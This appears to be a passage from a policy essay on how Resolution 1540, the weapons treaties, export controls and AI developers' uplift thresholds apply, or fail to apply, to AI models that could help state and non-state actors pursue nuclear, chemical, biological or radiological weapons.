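The controls in paragraph 3 would apply to the model only if it were useful for the weapons and covered by a treaty, arrangement or national list, because the UN Security Council's definition of "related materials" requires both. The company's own finding is good evidence that the model is useful for the weapons. A microbiology textbook might be too, so in practice the second condition determines whether the controls apply.

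None of the three weapons treaties covers AI models. The export control groups, such as the Australia Group, list "technology" as well as goods, which they define as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed product. If a model gave a customer abroad unpublished instructions for building a listed fermenter, that answer might be controlled technology, but the model itself would not be. The groups also exempt information in the public domain, and a model can help a novice a great deal just by explaining published research.

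These groups sometimes list software by what it can do. In 2021 the Australia Group agreed to control software that is designed for DNA synthesis machines and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A general chatbot falls outside that entry because it was not designed for those machines. The members could write a similar entry for AI models, but neither they nor the other main groups appear to have done so.

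The United States came closest to bringing AI models under the resolution, through its own control list. The Commerce Department's rule of January 2025 created an entry, numbered 4E091, for the weights of the most capable closed models, and the entry stayed in the regulations after the department said it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026. For 22 months, some model weights were therefore formally on a national control list and arguably met the definition of related materials. However, the entry selected models by the computing used to train them, so a smaller model that was unusually helpful to a novice could have fallen outside it.

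The new rule controls chips and rented computing power instead. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop foreign users from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so the rule mainly affects training and very large-scale use.

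The rule affects AI models only indirectly. Holland & Knight notes that it can apply when a data centre's customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A novice in the United States could use the same data centre without affecting anyone's need for a licence.

A government can also restrict a model without putting it on a control list. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export control powers against a specific frontier model. The concern was a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, not CBRN weapons. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Commerce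 Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to analyse and approve Fable 5. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). A temporary order to one company is hardly a "national control list", so it probably did not make the two models related materials.

Even if the United States put model weights back on its list, other countries might not have to control them. The definition refers to "national control lists" without saying whose, but the more sensible reading is that a list counts only for the government that wrote it. Otherwise, one government could create a duty for the other 192 UN members by changing its own regulations.

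The hypothetical model might be covered under a broader reading of paragraph 3, which requires states to establish domestic controls to prevent proliferation, "including" by controlling related materials. "Including" suggests that the duty extends beyond those materials, so a government that knew of a dangerous but unlisted model might have to act. This reading of the opening words is reasonable, but the resulting duty is vague. The detailed requirements that follow, on accounting, security and export licences, apply to "such items", which most naturally means weapons, means of delivery and related materials. A government could therefore accept the broader reading and still choose almost any response.

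### When supplying a model becomes assistance

Paragraph 2 requires states to ban assistance, and this ban does not depend on control lists. It applies to a company acting on its own account, because the company is itself a non-state actor. But the paragraph does not specify what a helper must know or intend, so national law has to settle that.

A 1999 American statute makes it a crime to distribute information about making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it in a violent federal crime, or to give such information to a particular person knowing that he intends to use it that way. Courts have not settled whether a company "distributes" what its model writes. If it does, the second offence could apply to a paid service. Suppose a customer's questions make it plain that he is planning an attack, the company's filter flags them, and an employee reads them but leaves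 the account open. The company then knows what the customer intends and continues to help him.

A company that releases a model's weights openly does not know who is using the model. If a million people download it and one in 100,000 wants a biological weapon, the company can expect ten such users but cannot identify any of them. It also does not want an attack, so neither offence fits. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 civil case about an Islamic State attack in Istanbul. The social media companies knew in general that the group used their platforms, but the Court held that this was not enough to make them liable for aiding the attack.

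Some countries' laws could reach further. Under a statute that covers recklessness, like Kiribati's on chemical weapons, a prosecutor could use a company's own test results to show that it knew of the risk. But this would give companies a reason not to test, since a competitor that had never tested its model would be safer from prosecution. A legislature could avoid this by requiring tests, or by treating a failure to check as knowledge. The American chip rule takes something like the second approach. Holland & Knight explain that if a foreign data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knows of the restricted use. A similar presumption could make AI companies check their account holders more carefully, but it would not help with anonymous downloads.

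Under the usual tests for assistance, a paid service can qualify once the company learns what a customer is doing, but an open-weight release on its own generally does not. Paragraph 2 is therefore least likely to cover open-weight releases, which have the greatest lasting effect on access.

### Securing something that anyone can copy

If model weights did count as related materials, the company's government would have to make sure they were accounted for and kept secure. The *Third issue of 1540 Compass* (2024), published by UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, explains that these duties apply during an item's production, storage, transport and use. The measures it covers include licences for facilities and checks on the reliability of staff.

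Some of this suits a model before release. A company can guard the buildings that house the weights, vet the staff and limit who may open the files. Accounting works less well because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, whereas an inspector who counts containers of nuclear material can notice that one is missing. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits per second could send in 56 seconds. A model with a trillion weights would take about 13 minutes.

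Export control officials have long dealt with a similar problem, known as intangible technology transfer. An engineer can email a blueprint or explain a process over the telephone without anything passing through customs. EU law therefore treats sending listed software or technology electronically as an export. American law also covers sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, known as a "deemed export". Governments rely mostly on the sender to apply for a licence and keep records that officials can audit.

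The same method could work reasonably well for unpublished weights. Only a few companies hold the weights of the most capable models, and they should know which data centres have copies. A government could require a licence before a company sent the weights abroad, and inspect its records afterwards. The licence would not prevent theft, but export licences for blueprints don't either. Controlling publication would be harder, because the government would have to remove the exemption for public information and require permission to publish a model, which is a much bigger step than adding an item to a list.

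A paid service raises a different problem, because the customer receives answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS used to advise that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity as a service, since the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. The November rule makes a large exception to that advice. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed legislation to do so.

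The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and in June the company disabled the two models for all customers. National Law Review explains that sorting users by nationality would be hard because a business may have built a model into internal tools or automated agents that pass on requests from foreign staff. The case shows that a government can have a service shut down quickly, though lawful customers lose it too. The government could not have done the same with weights that people had already downloaded.

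Officials who work on the resolution are aware of these problems. In March 2026 Japan and the Philippines held a forum in Manila on export controls that also covered AI. According to UNODA, officials there said that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge an export control system, and that how early people spotted risks and how thoroughly institutions followed their own compliance procedures mattered as much. That is a better description of what an AI company could do than anything in paragraph 3.

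### Using paragraph 8(d) without new law

Paragraph 8(d) calls on states to inform industry of its obligations "under such laws". This refers to existing laws, so a government cannot use the paragraph to make a company test its models or report the results. But many governments have laws against assisting weapons work. The European Union and the United States also have catch-all controls, which can require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that someone will use it for a weapon of mass destruction.

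The hypothetical company's government could explain how these laws apply to models and accounts. It could also name an office to receive reports of suspicious customers and invite the company to share its threshold findings in confidence. The outreach to DHL is a precedent, in which the company told the resolution's experts how it cooperates with regulators and discloses possible compliance problems. An AI company could do much the same, but it would screen questions as well as customers.

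At present, a developer's findings and a state's report to the committee have little in common:

| | Developer's threshold finding | State's report to the 1540 Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model | One country's laws and controls |
| What it assesses | How much the model could help a certain kind of attacker | Which private activities the state prohibits and which items it controls |
| Evidence | Tests and expert judgement | Statutes, regulations and control lists |
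| Timing | Usually around a major release | When the government chooses to send or update it |
| Main readers | Customers, the public and some regulators | The committee, its experts and other governments |

A government could send the 1540 Committee a full report without knowing whether any company on its territory has a model that helps novices make weapons. Governments could address this gap without a new form, because the committee's matrix has long had entries for catch-all clauses and intangible transfers, where they could explain how they treat model weights. They could also summarize local developers' findings, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

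The committee could also publish its own guide on AI services. It recently published its first voluntary technical reference guide, on national export controls, and could use the same format. All 15 members would have to agree. UNODA's support unit for the resolution has proposed an AI tool to help officials identify controlled items and detect proliferation risks, and has asked for partners and funding. The tool would improve enforcement of the existing lists but would not add models to them.

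### What governments and UN bodies have said

The United Arab Emirates was early to link AI to Resolution 1540. In a 2023 speech to the Security Council, Ambassador Mohamed Abushahab said that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire or develop weapons of mass destruction, and that governments and technology companies should jointly develop safeguards and monitoring. He did not say that Resolution 1540 already required this. The UAE Mission to the UN published the speech without a date, but the 2023 date follows from its reference to the adoption of Resolution 2663, in November 2022, as "last year".

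China made a similar point at the Council's meeting on the 1540 Committee in March 2026. Ambassador Fu Cong said that AI, gene editing and synthetic biology created new risks and that people could misuse them for proliferation, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). He wanted global governance of these technologies but opposed the abuse of export controls in the name of non-proliferation. These two positions are in tension because export controls are the main way an item becomes "related material".

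In the UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan told the same meeting that the spread of "new and advanced technologies" had made the threat more acute, but she did not name AI. She asked for stronger national measures, including control lists for sensitive dual-use items, and for the 2027 review to produce clear recommendations.

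When the Council has discussed AI separately, it has mostly looked at other dangers. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes an informal dialogue on 2 September about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) summarises the Council's 24 November meeting on new technologies and war, and its summary covers targeting, drones, disinformation and autonomous weapons. It also mentions an informal Council expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November.

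The Center argues that the Council lacks regular access to technical expertise on AI, and that its permanent members are too divided to create a formal body for the subject. The Center therefore recommends adapting what the Council already has. The 1540 Committee seems well suited to this because it has a mandate on these weapons and a group of experts, but in March 2026 it was short of experts and had no chair, and Russia opposed adding new technologies to its work.

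Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes extending the resolution explicitly to AI's influence on the development and spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with guidelines for implementation. She argues that dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, seem to fall outside the present text because its provisions concern things made specifically for proliferation. That is true of means of delivery but not of related materials. AI models are left out because they are not on a control list, and governments could add them to one without amending the resolution.

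Punzi also suggests that generative AI might itself become a weapon of mass destruction by spreading disinformation and propaganda. Covering that use would take the resolution far beyond nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and would probably make agreement harder. More usefully, she observes that Resolutions 2325 of 2016 and 2663 of 2022 already mention the risk that non-state actors will exploit rapid advances in science and technology. This gives the committee some basis for discussing AI now.

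More detailed proposals may come from 1540 TechHorizon, a project of British universities in partnership with the UN. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025) describes its first workshop, in London in September 2025. Participants at a symposium in June 2026 discussed AI, services used remotely, and intangible transfers, but contributors to the project's planned publication were still presenting article proposals.

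### The case against stretching the resolution

State practice so far counts against reading "related materials" to include published model weights. The International Court of Justice said in its 2010 opinion on Kosovo that interpreting a Council resolution may require looking at the later practice of UN bodies and affected states. If published weights were already related materials, every government that let a company release a capable open-weight model without controls might be in breach. The American and Chinese governments have both allowed such releases, and no Council member appears to have accused them of violating Resolution 1540.

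A wide reading would also affect many people who have nothing to do with weapons. The same general model may help a novice work with a pathogen and help a hospital diagnose patients, and the resolution's preamble says that preventing proliferation should not hamper international cooperation for peaceful purposes. Governments could reduce the damage by controlling only models that testing shows to have dangerous abilities, but they would first need to agree on the test, which developers have not managed to do among themselves. Countries that have no export control law for physical goods would struggle to license software.

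India objected on principle in 2004 that 15 governments were legislating for everyone. That objection would be stronger if the Council or its committee extended the resolution to a technology that nobody discussed at the time. With a new resolution, the Council would at least make the choice openly, but most countries would still have no vote.

The United States would probably block any decision that Resolution 1540 covers AI models. It can veto a Security Council resolution and withhold consensus in the 1540 Committee. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council in September 2025 that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The US order to Anthropic nine months later shows that the government accepts controls on models when it imposes them itself.

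Under that position, the resolution could still cover AI models in one way, because its definition includes items on national control lists. If the United States listed the weights of models that give novices significant uplift, paragraph 3 would oblige it to secure them and control their export, without a Security Council vote. But the United States could also remove the entry at any time, as it did with 4E091, and the duty would then end.

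## Which actors and uses remain uncovered

Each of the four example actors in the table below uses an AI model to try to make a known biological weapon, in a country that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Thresholds bind developers rather than the people who use their models, so in those rows the third column shows whether the developers' tests describe that kind of attacker. The answers about detection are estimates.

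| Actor | Rules | Does a rule apply? | Would anyone notice? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Treaties | Yes, through national law | Perhaps, if he buys materials or talks | Local police |
| Novice | Thresholds | Yes, he is the main test case | Often, if he uses an account; no, if he downloads a model | The developer |
| Novice | Resolution 1540 | Yes, his country must prohibit his work | Police might notice him; the 1540 Committee could notice only a missing law | Local police |
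| Funded group | Treaties | Yes, through national law | More likely, since a dozen people buy equipment and may talk | Police and intelligence services |
| Funded group | Thresholds | Only in part | Perhaps, if it uses an account | The developer |
| Funded group | Resolution 1540 | Yes, its country must prohibit its work | Suppliers and customs might, if it buys listed goods | Police and customs |
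| Proxy | Treaties | Yes for the ministry; attribution of the proxy's own work is open to argument | Only through spying, a defector or careless payments | Other states parties, if they can prove it |
| Proxy | Thresholds | Only in part | Unlikely, since it looks like a biotechnology firm | The developer |
| Proxy | Resolution 1540 | Disputed | Suppliers might, if it buys listed goods | Mainly the government that is paying it |
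| State laboratory | Treaties | Yes, the convention bans the work outright | Only foreign intelligence services, with luck | Other states parties, and the Security Council if nobody vetoes |
| State laboratory | Thresholds | Hardly, and not at all if it trains its own model | No, if it runs the model on its own computers | Nobody outside its government |
| State laboratory | Resolution 1540 | Only the controls on goods | Exporters might, if it buys listed goods abroad | Supplier countries |

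The ban on a state laboratory's weapons work is at least as clear as the ban on a novice's, but hardly anyone could discover or stop the laboratory's work.

Some of these gaps exist because no rule forbids the activity. In other cases a rule exists, but outsiders cannot check whether a government is keeping it, or a government breaks it more or less openly because nobody is able or willing to make it stop. A new treaty helps only where a rule is missing. Syria's government, for example, went on using chemical weapons after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

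### Where no rule applies

The NPT lets the five recognised nuclear-weapon states use AI to design warheads, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a nuclear uplift threshold. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council called on states outside the treaty to join as non-nuclear-weapon states and to follow its terms until then. The call was not binding, and all three still have nuclear weapons.

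The same resolution urged every state to refrain from nuclear test explosions and to join the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force. One argument for a test ban is that governments hesitate to rely on warheads they have never exploded. Better simulation, with or without AI, reduces that hesitation. A nuclear-armed state would reply, correctly, that simulation also lets it keep old warheads safe without testing. Governments left this gap open deliberately, so it is unreasonable to expect an AI company's usage policy to close it.

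Governments outside the biological or chemical convention are a smaller group. Four states have signed the biological convention without ratifying it. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, and developing a biological weapon would arguably do that. Four other states, including Israel, have not signed, so the convention places no obligations on them. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans using chemical and biological weapons in war, but not developing them.

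Almost every country has a rule against the funded group, but no AI threshold clearly covers it. Suppose a model cannot guide a novice through a laboratory procedure but can find the mistake in one that four trained scientists have written. It would stay below Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and below the threshold for novel weapons, because the group is copying an existing weapon. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels leave a similar gap between them. Google DeepMind's wording, which refers to actors with low to medium resources, might cover the group, depending on whether 5 million dollars counts as medium.

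Once a model crosses a novice threshold, the resulting filters also apply to the group's questions. The gap therefore matters most for models just below that threshold, including those from smaller developers, and for open-weight models, because their users can remove the safeguards.

The thresholds do not apply to a government that trains its own models, because American and European developers' policies cover only their own products. A developer in the same country might have a similar policy, but it could hardly enforce it against its own government. In both cases, the treaties are the only remaining rules.

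### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material, or exposes people to it, without a nuclear explosion. The best-known example is a "dirty bomb", which spreads the material with ordinary explosives. The three treaties do not ban such weapons as a class, and Resolution 1540 names only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its preamble mentions the IAEA's code of conduct on radioactive sources, but only to recognise that most states have taken measures like those the code recommends.

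Yet radiological weapons were the one domain in which Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift in their study for Amazon, before the company changed the model. They cite a 1979 joint American and Soviet proposal for their definition of a radiological weapon. The proposal set out the main elements of a treaty against developing, producing, stockpiling and using these weapons. Negotiators in Geneva worked on the treaty through the 1980s but did not finish it, partly because some governments also wanted to ban attacks on nuclear power stations. No binding ban appears to have followed. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on radiological weapons in December 2023, but such resolutions do not bind states.

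The main treaty in this area, the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, concerns individuals. The General Assembly adopted it in April 2005, and it entered into force in 2007. Its definition of "device" includes devices that disperse radioactive material or emit radiation. Each party must make it a crime to possess radioactive material, or to make or possess a device, with intent to kill, seriously injure, or do substantial damage to property or the environment. Using the material or damaging a nuclear facility is also an offence, and so are threats, attempts and complicity. A party that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite or prosecute them. Resolution 1887 called on every state to join the convention.

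Amazon's imagined extremist would commit the offence as soon as he had the material and the intent. The convention also covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime while knowing what the group intends. A company that kept serving a customer after learning of his group's plan might fall under that clause, though no court seems to have considered the question. If an attacker and his victims are from the same country and the crime takes place there, most of the convention's rules on cooperation do not apply, because that country can prosecute him itself.

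States are largely outside the convention. It does not govern what armed forces do in an armed conflict, or their other official duties where different rules of international law apply. It also does not address whether states may use nuclear weapons. If a state laboratory built and stored a radiological weapon, its government might not violate any weapons treaty.

Governments have shown some interest in radioactive weapons. Iraq tested a radiological bomb in 1987 and gave up the project. In 2006 Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, died in London after swallowing polonium-210. A British public inquiry found that two Russians had poisoned him, probably on behalf of Russia's security service, which Russia denies. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not clearly apply, because it defines a toxic chemical by its chemical action on living things and polonium kills by radiation.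 In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the killing under human rights law.

A dirty bomb would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon or a contagious disease, and armies have found little use for one. These are reasonable grounds for leaving the radiological weapons treaty unfinished. In this case, unusually, the developers' rules are broader than the treaties. Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft include radiological weapons in their thresholds, as does California in its definition of catastrophic risk.

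### Where nobody can check

The biological convention bans everything the state laboratory in the table is doing, but its parties have no agreed way to check for violations. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) defends the convention's broad definition of a weapon but identifies its critical weakness as the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of verification. The paper proposes judging a programme by its technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. These indicators would help an analyst compare two biodefence programmes if both governments disclosed some information about them.

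Inspectors would solve only part of the problem. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes pathogen lists and facility visits as increasingly inadequate, given what biotechnology and AI now make possible. Neither would catch a design that is not on a list and exists only as a file.

AI developers also have difficulty judging the purpose of research. According to Fakti's *The New Danger*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked many attempts by researchers to use AI for potential biological weapons research, including projects on variants of avian flu. Anthropic accepted that such research can also serve medicine. A trained person asking about these topics might work for a vaccine company, a university or a ministry, but the developer sees little more than the questions and a payment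 card.

A ministry's proxy can take advantage of the gap between weapons treaties, which bind states, and AI uplift thresholds, which focus on non-state actors. Whether its work counts as the state's depends on instructions that the ministry takes care not to write down, and whether it is a non-state actor depends on what authority it has. The AI company can see the proxy's questions but not the source of its money, which a foreign intelligence service may know without having seen the questions. Unless the two share information, neither has much reason to act.

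### Where nobody enforces

In October 2026 Damian Johnson, a senior British defence official, accused Russia of "continued use of chemical weapons" in direct violation of the convention, according to the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*. Russia denies using them. If the accusation is correct, Russia has continued to use chemical weapons despite a clear rule against them and evidence of a breach.

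The other parties can apply some pressure through their own sanctions and through votes. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, and in 2023 Russia lost its seat on the executive council. They can also take grave cases to the UN Security Council under the convention, but Russia has a veto there. Under Resolution 1887, breaches of non-proliferation obligations must also go to the Council, which then has to decide whether they threaten the peace.

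A proxy's home government funds and protects it. The country's police could easily close the proxy, but they answer to that government. Resolution 1540 depends on the same government to enforce the law against private weapons work.

AI changes the verification of weapons treaties more than their enforcement. A model may help a government hide a weapons programme, but it does not change which states can veto enforcement action in the UN Security Council.

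### Is the division of labour sensible?

Even if nearly all of this is true, the developers may be right to concentrate on private attackers. An AI company has no spies, inspectors or power to impose sanctions, and a government can train or steal a model if the company refuses to sell it one. Treaty bodies cannot screen millions of users. On this view, each system does what it can do well, and asking companies to police states as well would make them do both jobs badly. It would also require a private firm to decide which governments' biodefence programmes are really defensive.

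A biosecurity strategy published by RAND in August 2026 gives this view some support. In it, Steph Guerra and colleagues argue that different actors require different defences (RAND, 2026). Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group or a state programme is harder to stop, and higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught may be more likely to discourage it. Four of the strategy's nine measures restrict access to information, AI tools or biological supplies. Three aim at deterrence through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks, and two at detection, by monitoring the use of AI models and sharing warning signs.

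Other controls also constrain non-state actors more than states. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists a report in *Science* on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which the government adopted to deter bioterrorism. Such rules can catch a novice who needs a supplier, but a state laboratory can avoid them by making its own DNA.

The argument is right about enforcement. No company should promise to stop a determined government, and a threshold that required such a promise would be meaningless. The argument is much weaker on information. A division of labour requires somebody to do each job, but hardly anyone currently publishes measurements of how much a model helps a trained state team. Treaty bodies do not test models, and companies mostly test how much their models help other attackers. British and American government institutes test leading models but publish little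 of what they find about weapons.

The RAND strategy also combines the work of companies and governments. Its detection measures need infrastructure that no single company, agency or country can build, because signs that look harmless separately may point to a threat when combined. A company can leave the policing of states to governments and still report what it sees.

### Testing for states and reporting the results

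Developers could start by adopting the kind of threshold that Anthropic removed in February 2026. It would cover state programmes with expert teams and count speeding up their work as uplift. A company could promise to notify governments and improve its security against theft if a model crossed the threshold, rather than promise to withhold the model. Anthropic did not restore the threshold in the May or July versions of its policy, and no other major developer appears to have adopted one.

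A company would find this threshold very hard to test. The obstacles that slow a weapons programme down are mostly secret, so the company would have to guess or ask its own government for help. Weapons ministries could also learn from a published result which model was worth stealing. The company could keep the details confidential, and American nuclear officials have already helped Anthropic with a classifier. But then one government would learn before all others how useful the model was for weapons.

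AI developers already do some reporting to governments. Signatories of the EU's code of practice send reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office, and California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), citing the Washington Post, says that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats.

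The same account shows that a developer can give the government an excellent warning and find nobody with the time or clearance to judge it. About 30 specialists worked on biosecurity in the White House at the end of the Biden administration. By August 2026 a handful remained: a junior research fellow without access to classified information, a part-time RAND employee, two people from the CIA and an air force physician.

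Treaty bodies would be a fairer audience because they belong to all the parties, but they are less able to use the information. The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit has a staff of about four, and the European Leadership Network's *Sounding the alarm on AI-enhanced bioweapons* calls it severely under-resourced. A report to all the parties would also reach any party with a secret programme. The OPCW would be a better place to try such reporting because it has rules for handling confidential information, though its scientific advisers accept that it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

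### Declaring AI in biodefence

Parties to the biological convention already agree to report their biodefence programmes each year. They could add whether those programmes use AI to predict or design biological agents, and for what purpose. This question is becoming more pressing as interest in AI for biodefence grows. In 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former American policymakers, made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its programme, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026). The commission called for spending on AI for disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and tracing where an agent came from. UNN reports that the Pentagon is analysing billions of possible changes to antibodies, and foreign governments may well wonder what else such a programme could be used to calculate.

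Other governments could compare a declaration with scientific papers, purchases and job advertisements. The declaration would not prove anything by itself, but a false one could later serve as evidence.

However, honest governments would bear most of the risk. Russia already writes that it has nothing new to declare, and could say the same about AI. A truthful report might show an enemy which diseases worry a country's defenders and where those defenders work. Governments have some reason to fear this. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that Iran had declared to the IAEA. According to CBW Events (2026), Iran submitted the first working paper at the August 2026 session on the biological convention, and it concerned attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

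Diplomats have made some progress on the yearly reports. At one session, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to study a compromise, and the parties accepted the text that afternoon. However, no government appears to have proposed a separate entry for AI.

### President Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification ever since.

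Supporters saw a political opening. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the parties to spend less time analysing the details and more time using it. The Georgetown Security Studies Review argued that AI could analyse the necessary data faster and on a larger scale than human analysts. SIPRI (2026) examined how AI and distributed ledgers (shared records that are hard to alter secretly) could strengthen the ban's main functions.

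The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes what the American government did next. The passage had taken less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and no policy document accompanied it. The public heard nothing further for more than two months, and the United States then submitted no working paper on the plan to the December meetings in Geneva. Instead, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event on 15 December. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification again in his final paragraph, but without referring to AI. When a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone could make sure such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

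A trustworthy system would also need data that governments have not agreed to provide, and inspectors with a right to follow up its alarms. Inspectors matter because even a remarkably accurate system could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories, ten of which work on weapons, and an AI system flags 90% of the weapons laboratories and only 1% of the others. It would raise nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly eleven out of twelve would be wrong. Inspectors could sort them out in a few months. Without inspectors, each government would believe the alarms about its enemies. Russia and the United States would probably not trust each other's systems in any case.

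A year later, the sceptics have the stronger case about the American plan itself, but there is slightly more support for Fluegel's hope of an opening. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by 21 August 2026 delegates had agreed on almost every sub-paragraph about what future verification talks might cover. That is still far from an agreement to let inspectors into laboratories. UNIDIR and the convention's support unit also held discussions that week on how scientific and technical tools could support the convention.

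Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), warned that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Technology transfers are one of the main obstacles. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a dispute between states that want easier access to technology for peaceful purposes and states that want to keep their authority to refuse it. AI models would become part of that dispute, because a government that could not obtain one might say it needed the model for medicine.

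Individual delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice because it would cover investigations of alleged attacks. But the Protocol bans only use, so it would not help against weapons kept in storage.

### The Security Council and bilateral talks

The Security Council could issue guidance on how governments should apply Resolution 1540 to AI services and model weights. In paragraph 11 of the 2004 resolution, it announced that it might take further decisions. The Center on International Cooperation recommends that the Council receive regular briefings on AI and clarify when AI-related dangers amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, which would allow action under Chapter VII. The Center's diagnosis that the Council was built to deal with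 identifiable actors and attributable conduct applies well to the proxy.

Guidance of this kind would mostly improve the rules for the novice and the funded group. Even unanimous guidance on non-state actors would affect state laboratories only through the goods they buy abroad. Agreement is politically difficult because Russia opposes including new technologies in the 1540 Committee's work and the United States rejects central control of AI. No new guidance on AI has followed, and the next natural occasion for it is the review due in December 2027.

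Two governments can reach an agreement without needing 15 or 189 to consent. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. The two countries train many of the most capable models, including the open-weight ones that other governments can download. They could agree to warn each other about signs of misuse, or to test models for biological risks before publishing them. In a YouGov poll for NTI and ReThink Media, nearly 80% of registered US voters thought that working with China on catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism was in the interest of national security.

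Less than four weeks before the announcement, Lewis's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) dismissed calls for an international agreement to control the use of AI for biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". The dialogue does not prove Lewis wrong, because talking is easier than agreeing on limits, and neither government appears to have promised any limit on weapons research. The two governments can also discuss terrorists much more easily than their own laboratories, since the United States has doubts about China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and China says it complies.

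An earlier attempt at such talks failed. In September 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet biological programme existed, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to open sites to one another. Teams visited civilian facilities in all three countries, but the governments could not agree on access to military ones. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia's main military biological laboratories have stayed closed to foreign inspectors.
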